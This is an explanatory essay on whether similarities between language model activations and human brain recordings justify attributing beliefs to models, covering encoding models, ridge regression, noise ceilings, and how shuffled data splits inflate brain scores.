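# Do similarities between language models and the brain justify attributing beliefs to the models?

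## What is a brain score, and what claim about beliefs is it asked to support?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word or a missing word. It can then produce text of its own. Over the past decade, neuroscientists have compared these models with people. They record a person's brain activity while the person reads or hears a story, give the model the same story, and test whether the numbers inside the model predict the recording. The numbers often do to some degree, and a brain score measures how well.

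Many papers call this relation "brain alignment". "Brain correspondence" is a clearer term because "alignment" also refers to making AI act as people intend. Brain correspondence covers any reproducible statistical relation between a model's internal numbers and brain activity.

The finding comes from the neuroscience of language, but it bears on a dispute about AI. Users, journalists and researchers often describe language models as believing, intending or deceiving, and it is unclear when these descriptions are literally true. Similarity to the brain looks like relevant evidence, because if a model handles language as people do, and people have beliefs, perhaps the model has beliefs too. Whether this reasoning works depends first on what a brain score measures, and the measurement is much less direct than the phrase "brain-like" suggests.

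### Recording a model and a brain

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from across the input (Lopopolo, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2024, *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language*). The list for "bank" in a sentence about rivers therefore ends up different from the list for "bank" in a sentence about loans. The numbers that a text produces at a given layer are the model's activations. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which much of this research still uses, is tiny by 2026 standards, with 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per token at each layer.

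The most common way to measure brain activity for these comparisons is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It tracks blood oxygen, which changes some seconds after nearby neurons become more active. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, about 100,000 in a typical dataset. One scan of the whole brain takes one to four seconds (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*), and a listener hears several words in that time. Electrocorticography (ECoG) is fast enough to measure the brain's response to a sentence word by word. It uses electrodes that surgeons place on the surface of the brain, usually in patients with epilepsy, but it covers less of the brain than fMRI. One widely used ECoG dataset has 97 language-responsive electrodes in five people.

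Most of the relevant studies focus on the language network, a set of frontal and temporal brain areas, mostly on the left, that respond selectively to language. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) review the evidence for this network in *The language network as a natural kind*. These areas respond when people understand or produce speech, writing or sign, and damage to them in adulthood causes aphasia, a loss of the ability to understand or produce language.

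The exact position of these regions differs from person to person, so researchers begin with a short "localizer" scan. The participant reads sentences and strings of pronounceable nonsense, such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". Researchers treat the voxels that respond more to the sentences as that person's language network. The task hardly matters. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, 52 participants read both kinds of text under six task conditions, and the same voxels responded more to the sentences each time. Stanford University (2026) reports a study that instead identified a language network from patterns of connectivity in more than 1,900 scans.

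### Fitting an encoding model

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from features of whatever the person saw or heard. The method is older than today's language models and also works for pictures and music. In the studies at issue, the features are a language model's activations.

In the larger experiment of the Pereira2018 dataset, nine people read 384 sentences in 96 short passages. Each sentence was on the screen for four seconds, followed by a four-second pause. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 XL each passage from its beginning up to and including the sentence in question, so that the model had the same context as the reader. A sentence of twelve tokens yields twelve lists of numbers at each layer, but the brain data have only one value per voxel per sentence. The researchers therefore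 reduced the twelve lists to one by keeping the last token's list, averaging, or summing. For each layer, this produces a table *X* with 384 rows, one per sentence, and 1,600 columns. The measured responses of each voxel form a column *y* of 384 values.

The blood signal peaks several seconds after the neural activity behind it. In Pereira2018, the pauses let analysts estimate a single response per sentence before modelling begins. A continuous story has no such pauses, so researchers usually copy the features at several delays and fit a separate weight for each copy. In the tutorial by Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, the response at 30 seconds is a weighted sum of the features at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) uses four delays, from two to eight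 seconds. With this method, researchers need not assume that blood flow has the same time course everywhere in the brain, but they must fit more weights. With four delays, the 1,600 columns of GPT-2 XL become 6,400.

The next task is to find weights *w*, one per column, such that the weighted sum *Xw* comes close to *y*. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error and nothing else, does badly here. With 1,600 weights and 384 sentences it can reproduce the training data exactly, noise included, and then it predicts new data poorly. Ridge regression adds a cost for large weights. It minimises

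||*y* − *Xw*||² + λ||*w*||²

where ||*y* − *Xw*||² is the squared prediction error, ||*w*||² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how much the size of the weights counts against the error. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the predictions flatten out. The solution is *w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Analysts choose λ by trying a range of values on a portion of the training data, and they fit a separate *w* for every voxel.

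*Syntactic Structure Processing in the Brain while Listening* (2023) is typical in using ridge regression, a linear method, and leaving more complicated models for later work. This restraint is sensible because an arbitrarily complicated map from model to brain might do the interesting processing itself, and a good prediction would then reveal little about the model's activations. A linear map can only select, reweight and add up what is already in the activations.

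The fit may still depend on a small part of the 1,600 numbers and give the rest weights near zero, so a high score does not mean that most of the layer's activity has any counterpart in the voxel.

The test uses data that were not used to fit the regression. In *The neural architecture of language*, the most cited study of this kind, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) fitted the regression on 80% of the stimuli, predicted the responses to the other 20%, and correlated the predictions with the recorded responses. They did this five times, holding out a different fifth each time. Whether the analyst holds out scattered sentences or whole passages can change the result a great deal.

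Other choices can also change the score. *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing* (2026) combines 23 participants, two tasks, six models, eight layers, five delays and five "look-ahead" values, for a total of 55,200 sets of regressions. It also separately analyzes the 10,000 voxels with the highest correlations in each participant. Schrimpf and colleagues report the best-performing layer of each model. None of this is improper, and when Hadidi and colleagues chose the layer on separate validation data instead of the test data, their results barely changed. But GPT-2 XL doesn't have a single brain score, because each score applies to one layer, one set of voxels and one procedure.

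When an encoding model successfully predicts brain activity, Dupré la Tour and colleagues conclude that some information in the model's features is also present in that activity. Even this conclusion requires care, because a feature can predict activity through its correlation with something else. In their example, people watched silent film clips, and the features were labels for the objects and actions on screen. As expected, the labels predicted activity in the visual areas that respond to categories such as faces and bodies. They also predicted activity in early visual areas, which process simple properties of the image, because certain objects in the films tended to appear with certain kinds of motion. Once the regression also included features for motion, the labels predicted activity only in the category areas.

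### From correlation to brain score

Suppose the correlation between predicted and recorded responses in a hypothetical voxel is *r* = 0.3. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that a linear relation accounts for, so the prediction captures 9% of the variation in this voxel. Some of the rest comes from the scanner, breathing or drifting attention, and no model of the text could predict it. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach on such data.

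Suppose the voxel's responses, averaged over all repetitions of each sentence, have a variance of 4 units, of which 1 comes from real differences between sentences and 3 from noise. Even a model that predicted the true responses exactly would correlate with these noisy measurements at only √(1/4) = 0.5, which is the ceiling. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) derive ceilings on this principle in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*. Researchers can't observe the two parts of the variance separately, so they present the same stimuli repeatedly and check how far the responses agree. If they split this voxel's repetitions into two halves and averaged each, the noise variance in each half would be 6 units, and the halves would correlate at only about 0.14.

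If the ceiling is 0.5, a correlation of 0.3 is 60% of the ceiling. Squaring the correlation shows that the model explains 9% of the total variance, which is 36% of the variance that any model could explain. All three percentages correctly describe the same voxel, and studies differ in which kind they report. Schrimpf and colleagues divide the correlation by the ceiling, so their brain score corresponds to the 60%, and a reader who takes it for a share of variance will overestimate the fit. Other studies report *R*², the share of variance that the predictions explain without being rescaled. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues point out that *R*² drops when predictions have the right shape but the wrong scale, while a correlation does not. *R*² can also be negative on new data.

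The arithmetic matters most for the best-known claim in this literature, that the strongest models predict nearly 100% of the explainable variance in neural responses to sentences. Explainable variance is the variance below the ceiling, and the ceilings were low in the three datasets Schrimpf and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Material | People | Ceiling (correlation) | Share of total variance at the ceiling |
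|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | fMRI, short passages | 10 | 0.32 | about 10% |
| Fedorenko2016 | ECoG, single sentences | 5 | 0.17 | about 3% |
| Blank2014 | fMRI, spoken stories | 5 | 0.20 | 4% |

The last column squares the ceilings, and it is approximate because each ceiling summarises many voxels or electrodes. On Pereira2018, "100%" means a correlation of about 0.32, which explains roughly a tenth of the variance in the recordings. The rest includes any brain activity that did not repeat reliably, so not all of it is meaningless. Schrimpf and colleagues cite a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from single cells in the primate visual system, where "100%" would explain about two thirds of the variance. The variance explained falls quickly as scores drop below 100%. GPT-2 XL scored 32% on the spoken stories, which is a correlation of about 0.06 and less than half a percent of the total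 variance.

Ceilings also differ in kind. The invented voxel's ceiling came from repeated measurements of one person. Schrimpf and colleagues instead used some participants' recordings to predict another's, and extrapolated to an unlimited number of people. A model therefore scores 100% when it predicts your brain activity as accurately as other people's recordings would. This is a sensible target for a model of the average reader, but it can leave out differences in belief. Suppose two people read the same sentence about a politician and only one accepts it. That difference may well show in their brains, but unless other people's recordings happen to predict it, it lies above the ceiling, along with the noise, and a model can reach 100% without capturing any of it.

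The ceiling is itself an estimate and can be too low, so a score of 100% doesn't establish that a model has captured everything it could in the brain data. In *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual*, dividing by the ceiling would have pushed some correlations above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, so the researchers set a minimum ceiling of 0.3.

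### From a brain score to a belief

A belief is a state of taking something to be true. On most accounts, it also responds to evidence and guides action. An intention is a state of being settled on doing something or bringing something about. Deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something the deceiver believes is false, so it requires both belief and intention. A model that gives the wrong date for a treaty has made a false statement, but it has deceived someone only if it believed another date was correct and intended to mislead.

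Belief is therefore the place to start, and an argument from brain scores to beliefs needs five steps:

1. *The score is real.* The activations predict held-out brain activity, and the result does not come from a flaw in the fitting or in the choice of test data.
2. *The score reflects language.* The prediction rests on information about words, grammar and meaning, and not on something simpler that accompanies them, such as the length of a sentence or its place in the passage.
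3. *The score shows shared computation.* Model and brain transform their input in the same way, beyond carrying some of the same information.
4. *The shared computation belongs to belief.* It is part of what makes a human state a belief, and not only part of how people process sentences.
5. *So the model has beliefs.*

This chain of argument is a reconstruction. Several authors take individual steps in it, but no known paper argues from a brain score all the way to a belief, and it would be unfair to attribute the conclusion to the neuroscientists. Schrimpf and colleagues write about how the brain processes language, and their discussion describes language models as lacking meaning, which fits poorly with attributing beliefs to them.

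Researchers most readily take brain scores as evidence of shared computation. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues observe that their field uses prediction accuracy to indicate how well a model describes the computations behind a brain function. Dupré la Tour and colleagues allow a much weaker claim, which concerns only information. A mercury thermometer and an electronic one carry the same information about a room's temperature, and either predicts the other almost perfectly, yet they work in quite different ways. Schrimpf and colleagues say more tentatively that AI research seems to be converging on architectures that "might capture key aspects of language processing". The title of *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* has no such hedge, but a shared conceptual space is not a shared way of computing. *Making sense of transformer success* treats comparisons with the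 brain as one kind of explanation for why language models work so well. Hadidi and colleagues, by contrast, warn against taking high scores as evidence that models share theoretically interesting properties with brains.

The step to belief is different because better recordings alone cannot settle it. It depends partly on what the language network does, and Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish that network from the systems that support reasoning and thinking about other minds. It also depends on what a belief is, and on some theories a system's inner workings don't matter to whether it has beliefs. Even if understanding a sentence is part of coming to believe it, understanding is not enough. Someone who reads in a novel that the house is on fire understands the sentence without believing that a real house is burning. A model could share with that reader everything that goes into understanding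 the sentence and still have no beliefs.

If any step in the chain fails, this argument for beliefs in language models fails, but other arguments for them are unaffected. A system that computes nothing like a brain could still have beliefs if having them depends on how the system behaves, or if its states play the same role that beliefs play in people through different computations.

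## How well do language models predict activity in the brain's language areas?

Language models predict activity in the language areas better than chance. Researchers have found this using fMRI, electrodes on the brain and magnetic sensors outside the head, in readers and listeners of several languages. Their accuracy is hard to summarize in one number because published correlations range from about 0.05 to 0.82. The low figure is an average over the whole brain for isolated sentences, which were not repeated to average out the noise. The high figure comes from the best-predicted voxel of one person, who supplied 20 hours of training data and then heard the test story ten times.

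Most of the well-known studies date from 2019 to 2023 and used GPT-2 or models like it. Later work has upheld some of their claims and narrowed others.

### Context improves the prediction

Early encoding models of language used static embeddings, word vectors that are the same in every sentence. A transformer's activations are contextual embeddings, which change with the surrounding text. In 2018 Jain and Huth reported that contextual embeddings predict fMRI responses better than static ones. Toneva and Wehbe's *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) compared four models with brain recordings of people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, varying the layer and the amount of preceding text. Toneva and Wehbe mainly used the recordings to interpret the models, whereas most later studies use models to learn about the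 brain.

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, tested how much context contributes to prediction. They took GPT-2's vectors for the words of a 30-minute podcast and averaged them for each word, so that "monkey" had the same vector in sentence 5 as in sentence 50. The averaged vectors predicted brain activity only about as well as a static embedding. Prediction also became much worse when they swapped vectors between occurrences of the same word. GPT-2's original vectors predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 where the static embedding had failed.

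Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, found the same advantage of context in 102 people who read 400 unrelated Dutch sentences. They recorded each person with fMRI and with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field millisecond by millisecond. Word vectors predicted brain activity better than purely visual features did, most clearly about 400 milliseconds after a word appeared. Adding context improved the predictions further, and this gain peaked at around one second. Because the advantage of context holds across languages, recording methods and research groups, it is one of the best-supported results in this literature.

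### Do better word predictors have higher brain scores?

Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models on the datasets Pereira2018, Fedorenko2016 and Blank2014. They concluded that the best transformers predict nearly 100% of the explainable variance, and that models that are better at predicting the next word have higher brain scores, while performance on other language tasks is unrelated to brain scores. They also concluded that a model's architecture, meaning its units and how they connect, contributes to the score even before training.

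GPT-2 XL scored nearly 100% on Pereira2018 but far lower on the spoken stories. Later reanalyses dispute how much of the Pereira2018 score comes from language.

The relation with next-word prediction has held up better, within limits. Schrimpf and colleagues used ready-made models that differed in many ways, any of which might have produced the relation. Caucheteux and King instead trained dozens of small transformers on the same Wikipedia text and measured them at 100 stages of training. In the middle layers, a model's accuracy at predicting words correlated with its brain score at 0.81 for fMRI and 0.86 for MEG. But the most accurate models did not have the highest brain scores. They predicted 46% of words correctly, while fMRI scores were highest for models that predicted 32% and MEG scores for models that predicted 43%.

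The correlations were very small. A middle layer of a trained model reached an average of 0.048 with fMRI, against an estimated ceiling of 0.060, and 0.041 with MEG, against an estimated ceiling of 0.020 that was evidently too low. Untrained networks with random weights also scored above chance, at 0.019 for fMRI. These results are consistent with Caucheteux and King's conclusion that language algorithms "partially converge towards brain-like solutions".

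In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) revised the claim about architecture. They compared two untrained copies of GPT-2 on Pereira2018. One used the standard starting weights from a widely used software library and scored well above chance. For the other, the researchers drew all the weights from a single bell curve, and it scored about zero. The architecture alone therefore does not produce the above-chance score.

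A common objection to using language models as models of people is that they train on far more words than anyone hears. Hosseini and colleagues addressed this in the same study by training GPT-2 models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The model trained on 100 million words, which is near the top of estimates for what a child hears by age ten, predicted the fMRI responses as well as the fully trained GPT-2. The models trained on 1 million and 10 million words did significantly worse. The researchers suggest that a "developmentally realistic amount of training" may be enough for this level of prediction.

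Their second experiment complicates the comparison with children. The model with 100 million words was trained on the same text more than ten times. In the second experiment, a GPT-2 model was trained on a much larger collection, with few repeated passages in the early stages. After about 100 million tokens it still scored significantly below the fully trained model, and it reached the same level only by about 1 billion. The amount of language a child hears in ten years is therefore enough if the model is trained on it many times, but a child cannot hear all that speech again. The result also depends on the architecture, because a similar model that uses context from both directions still lagged after training on 100 million words.

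Hosseini and colleagues also found that brain scores stop rising once a model predicts words well enough. Schrimpf and colleagues had taken the original correlation as evidence that predictive processing "fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain". Their co-author Nancy Kanwisher was more careful, saying in AZoLifeSciences' *Internal workings of next-word prediction models closely fit the human brain* (2021) that the fit "very indirectly suggests" this. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth dispute the inference and offer another explanation for the same scores.

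### Signals before a word arrives

Goldstein and colleagues looked for prediction in the brain more directly. They recorded from 1,339 electrodes in the brains of nine patients with epilepsy, who listened to the podcast without being asked to predict anything. The researchers then fitted encoding models to predict brain activity from each word's static vector at many points in time around the word. The models' predictions were most accurate 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but they were above chance up to 800 milliseconds before it began.

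Neighbouring words are related, so this early signal might only reflect the previous word. To test this, the researchers replaced the vectors with arbitrary numbers that carried no information about which words are similar, and removed word pairs that occurred more than once. The early signal remained significant. They also analysed the words GPT-2 had predicted correctly separately from those it had got wrong. When the prediction was wrong, brain activity before the word corresponded to the predicted word, and activity afterwards corresponded to the word people heard. Guesses from fifty volunteers, who worked through the transcript and typed a guess for each next word, gave similar results. The volunteers were right 28% of the time on average, and the words they found easy to predict were mostly those GPT-2 predicted well (*r* = 0.79).

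Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and language models "share three fundamental computational principles": both predict the next word before it arrives, compare the prediction with the word that comes, and represent words in context. This is one of the most explicit claims of shared computation in the literature, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because they add that "the internal word-processing mechanisms are not the same". They claim that people and models do some of the same things with words, which leaves open how either does them. The evidence for prediction before word onset comes from nine patients listening to a single story, and how to interpret it is part of the dispute over next-word prediction.

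If the brain predicts upcoming words, it may look more than one word ahead. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, tested this with fMRI recordings of 304 people, who each listened to about 26 minutes of stories on average. Predictions from GPT-2's activations for the current word correlated with brain activity at 0.23 in the best-predicted region, which the researchers put at 60% of the ceiling. They then added GPT-2's activations for seven upcoming words. Scores rose by 23% on average, and the gain was largest when the seven-word window ended eight words ahead, about three seconds of speech. Using random vectors instead of the upcoming words' activations gave no gain. The words that improved predictions most were further ahead for frontal regions than for temporal regions.

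Caucheteux and colleagues concluded that the brain predicts language over several timescales at once, whereas GPT-2 is trained to predict only the next word. But their encoding model was given vectors for words that the listeners later heard, so its higher scores don't show that the brain had predicted those words. When they used GPT-2's own continuations of the story instead, the gain was smaller but similar in pattern. They also retrained GPT-2 to predict its own internal state eight words later, which raised scores in some frontal and parietal regions by a little over 2%, far less than the 23% from adding the upcoming words.

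*Deep language algorithms predict semantic comprehension from brain activity* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2022) tested whether GPT-2's ability to predict listeners' brain activity is related to how well they understand a story. The 101 listeners answered a questionnaire after each story. The better GPT-2 predicted a listener's brain activity, the better that listener understood the story, with a correlation of 0.50. Simple features of the sound, such as the rate of words and the stress on syllables, gave a correlation of only 0.17. The researchers infer that GPT-2 and the brain share representations that matter for comprehension. Attention is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. A listener whose mind wanders will answer fewer questions correctly, and their brain activity will follow the story less closely, so any good description of the story would predict it less well.

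### Larger models and instruction tuning

GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) tested models with up to 175 billion parameters on brain recordings from three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. Prediction scores averaged over the whole cortex, not just the language network, rose by about 15% between 125 million and 30 billion parameters and then levelled off. Training on brain data from ten times as many stories more than doubled the score.

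Antonello and colleagues suggest that the levelling off may come from the regression rather than the models. OPT-66B, a model from Meta with 66 billion parameters, has 9,216 numbers per token at each layer. With four delays, the regression has to fit 36,864 weights for every voxel from about 33,000 time points. They also found that the numbers from a model with a long context can indicate how recently the scan began. This inflated some scores by up to 20%, so they left out the first 100 seconds of each test story. They were bolder on interpretation, writing that an encoding model that predicts well across new stimuli "must use similar representations to the brain".

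Size has continued to matter in later work, such as *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (2026). It is less clear whether further training also matters. Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, which helps turn a system that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) compared 8 base models with 17 instruction-tuned versions on three small fMRI datasets and found that tuning raised brain scores by 6.2% on average. A model trained on the same material without the instructions also improved, though by less, so part of the gain came from the extra text alone.

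In *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared language models with brain scans and eye movements recorded while fifty people read five science articles. Larger models fitted both better, but instruction-tuned models did no better than base models of the same size.

| Study and material | Base model | Score | Instruction-tuned versions | Score |
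|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aw and colleagues, three English datasets | LLaMA 13B | 0.220 | Vicuna 13B | 0.229 |
| Aw and colleagues, three English datasets | LLaMA 33B | 0.227 | Vicuna 33B | 0.232 |
| Gao and colleagues, English articles | LLaMA 7B | 0.500 | Alpaca 7B, Vicuna 7B | 0.501, 0.492 |
| Gao and colleagues, English articles | LLaMA 13B | 0.583 | Alpaca 13B, Vicuna 13B | 0.579, 0.576 |
| Gao and colleagues, Chinese audiobook | LLaMA 3 8B | 0.158 | LLaMA 3 8B Instruct | 0.158 |
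| Gao and colleagues, Chinese audiobook | LLaMA 3 70B | 0.199 | LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | 0.174 |

Scores can be compared only within the same study and dataset. Aw and colleagues used activations, as most studies do, while Gao and colleagues used attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier word when it processes a later one. Before fitting, Gao and colleagues also subtracted two patterns that all the models share, attention to the current word and to the word just before it. The subtraction affects even their main result. With it, scores rise from 0.384 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.624 for LLaMA 65B, but without it the same two models score 0.639 and 0.700, according to the supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*. Their text reports no difference between base and tuned models on the Chinese audiobook, but the 70B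 base model has a clear lead in the supplement.

Instruction tuning therefore has at most a small effect on brain scores, and whether it raises or lowers them is unsettled. But tuning changes a model's behaviour a great deal, and users speak of a model's beliefs in large part because of how tuned assistants behave. If brain scores hardly change when that behaviour appears, they probably don't track whatever prompts people to attribute beliefs.

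Aw and colleagues also found that, across models, brain scores correlated at 0.81 with results on a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and they concluded that world knowledge is "a key factor" in brain correspondence. But brain scores correlated even more strongly with model size, at 0.95, and larger models generally know more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of size. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) instead concludes that the language network is "best modeled by formal, rather than functional, aspects of language". Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, while functional competence is the ability to use language with world knowledge, reasoning and social understanding. This result doesn't help the case for attributing beliefs to models, because knowledge of the world is part of functional competence.

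### Recent models and real conversation

Recent studies look at more than average scores. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) reports that the sequence of layers in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 can model the sequence of activity over time in Broca's area, a frontal language region. The researchers fitted a separate encoding model for each electrode, layer and time lag, and they call the result "evidence of the shared computational principles between LLMs and the human brain". This is stronger evidence than a single high score, because a model could predict the total activity well and still get the order wrong.

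*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compares six models that specialise in different cognitive domains. For each brain system, it ranks them by how much better they predict activity inside the system than outside it. This change of method is useful because a model that predicts activity slightly better everywhere gains no advantage.

Stories and isolated sentences also leave out most of what people do with language. For *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* (2025), eight Japanese speakers talked with an experimenter from inside an fMRI scanner, each covering 27 topics over about three hours. The researchers gave an instruction-tuned GPT model the words spoken at each moment, plus 1 to 32 seconds of earlier conversation, and fitted separate encoding models for speaking and listening. Some representations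 were shared between speaking and listening. The correspondence between language models and the brain therefore extends beyond passive story listening to conversation.

Conversation is difficult to record with fMRI because speaking moves the head, which disturbs the signal. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) follows a similar approach and removes activity related to head motion before fitting. The conversation results come from only eight speakers in one language, so they need to be repeated before they can be trusted as much as the results on stories.

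None of the scores above comes from the strongest commercial models, because companies do not publish those models' activations. Researchers rely on models with open weights instead.

### Many papers, fewer datasets

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (February 2026) describes the correspondence between models and the brain as well established, but adds that "the underlying reasons for this relationship remain unclear". There are fewer independent tests than papers, because scanning is expensive and researchers share data. Schrimpf, Aw and Hosseini and their colleagues all used the Pereira2018 dataset, as did the 2026 study of expert models. The result for models trained on a child-sized amount of language rests on that dataset alone, apart from a reading-time test that Hosseini and colleagues set aside because untrained models also did well on it. The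 eight-word forecast and the link with comprehension both come from one public collection of story recordings.

*The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* also makes the nine patients' data public, with tutorials that reproduce earlier findings. Anyone can check the analysis, but repeating it on the same nine people's data cannot show whether the signals before word onset would appear in others. The basic correspondence between models and brain activity and the advantage of context do not depend on any single dataset. The effect of model size also appears in separate groups of participants, although its strength varies with the method.

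## How much of the prediction comes from language and not from the design of the experiment?

Schrimpf and colleagues' score of nearly 100% on Pereira2018 came from a test that was easier than it appears. They held out a random fifth of the sentences, so when a sentence from a four-sentence passage is held out, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of the other three is in the training data. This makes the test easier because brain recordings show temporal autocorrelation, meaning that samples close together in time resemble each other more than samples far apart. The text only partly explains this resemblance.

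A reader who is tired or distracted during one sentence of a four-sentence passage about beekeeping is probably tired or distracted during the other three. Blood oxygen also changes slowly, so the measured responses to the four sentences tend to be similar. A regression trained on sentences 1, 3 and 4 can therefore predict the response to sentence 2 fairly well with a value close to the other three. The model's activations only have to indicate that the four sentences belong together, and they do when the model receives the passage as context.

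A shuffled split chooses test samples at random, so their neighbours can end up in the training data. A contiguous split prevents this by holding out whole passages, stories or stretches of time. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, point out that much brain activity has nothing to do with the task. With shuffled splits, a model can appear to predict any of that activity that lasts for the whole passage.

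The problem also affects longer recordings. *LITcoder* (2025), which introduces a software library for encoding models, found that shuffled splits inflated scores relative to contiguous splits on two collections of story recordings, Narratives and Little Prince. The library also offers a stricter contiguous split that discards samples near the boundary between training and test data, because those samples can leak information too.

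### A baseline with no language in it

To measure how high a score autocorrelation can produce by itself, Hadidi and colleagues built a set of features that contains no information about words. They call it the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM).

For the 384 sentences in the larger Pereira2018 experiment, the construction starts with a table of 384 rows and 384 columns. Each sentence's row has a 1 in its own column and 0 in the rest, so all the sentences are equally different from one another. The researchers then blur each row, but only across the columns for sentences from the same passage. In a four-sentence passage, a narrow blur might turn the second sentence's 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, while the other 380 columns stay at zero.

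Sentences from the same passage now have similar vectors. Vectors for sentences from different passages are never non-zero in the same column, so they are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them column by column and adding the results gives zero. The table would be the same whatever words the passages contained.

The only adjustable setting is the width of the blur. Hadidi and colleagues tried 48 widths so that the blur would get as many attempts as GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. In the 2024 version of the analysis, the best width for Pereira2018 was 2.2 sentences, which makes all four vectors in a passage quite similar.

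Rewriting the ridge regression shows why this works. Its prediction for a held-out sentence is

*ŷ* = *k*(*K* + λ*I*)⁻¹*y*

where *y* contains the training responses, *K* contains the similarity of each training sentence to every other, and *k* contains the similarity of the held-out sentence to each training sentence. With OASM, similarities between passages are all zero. The prediction is therefore a blend of the responses to the other sentences in the same passage. If the whole passage is missing from the training data, *k* is zero throughout, and the regression can only guess the average response. OASM's score with contiguous splits is zero by construction.

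With shuffled splits, GPT-2 XL did not score significantly higher than OASM on any of the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. This held whether Hadidi and colleagues took the last token of each sentence, averaged the tokens or summed them, and whether they used ordinary least squares or ridge regression.

Similar scores could still come from predicting different things, so the researchers also measured the overlap. They fitted a regression with both sets of features and calculated

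Ω = 1 − (*R*²(both) − *R*²(OASM)) / *R*²(GPT-2 XL)

Suppose GPT-2 XL explains 5% of the variance, OASM 6%, and the two together 7%. GPT-2 XL then adds 1 percentage point to OASM, which is a fifth of the 5% it explains alone. OASM accounts for the other four fifths, so Ω is 80%. In the real data, OASM accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained in Pereira2018, over 50% in Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100% in Blank2014. Adding GPT-2 XL to OASM significantly improved the prediction in about 20% of voxels in Pereira2018, about 30% of electrodes in Fedorenko2016, and none of the 60 brain regions in Blank2014.

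The figures for Blank2014 are the least stable, because GPT-2 XL explains so little of the variance that calculating Ω means dividing by a number close to zero. Feghhi and colleagues found that OASM explained more than 100 times as much variance as GPT-2 XL on that dataset. They suggest that this is partly because Blank2014 has a scan every two seconds, whereas the sentences in Pereira2018 are eight seconds apart, so neighbouring samples in Blank2014 are likely to be more alike.

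OASM probably captures some activity that the language caused, because sentences in the same passage share a topic and are presented close together in time. The 80% overlap therefore doesn't mean that 80% of GPT-2 XL's prediction is an artefact. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of language and timing can't be separated in these datasets. But if a table that contains no words can match a model's score, that score is not evidence that the model has captured anything about language.

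They identified eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly said so. Two of the others reported results that otherwise look informative. Hosseini and colleagues found that training on a child-sized amount of text is enough for high brain scores, and Aw and colleagues found that instruction tuning raises brain scores. Both results need repeating with contiguous splits. The result on child-sized training is especially doubtful, since OASM matches the fully trained GPT-2 XL without any training text.

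### What changes when whole passages are held out

With contiguous splits, GPT-2 XL's scores fell but stayed significantly above OASM's on all three datasets. OASM scored zero, so beating it is a low bar, but the result shows that leakage doesn't explain the whole effect.

The pattern across layers changed more than the overall score. In Pereira2018, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. The two patterns were negatively correlated, with values between −0.60 and −0.86 depending on how the researchers combined the tokens. Blank2014 showed a similar reversal for two of the three ways of combining tokens, but Fedorenko2016 did not. Leakage can therefore change which layer looks most like the brain, so a study that reports only the best layer may be reporting the wrong one.

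The ranking of model types changed too. Schrimpf and colleagues had found that unidirectional transformers, which use only the preceding text, predicted brain activity better than bidirectional ones, which use the text on both sides of a word. This seemed to fit the idea that the brain predicts upcoming words. With contiguous splits, Hadidi and colleagues found that unidirectional transformers had no consistent advantage over bidirectional transformers or recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time.

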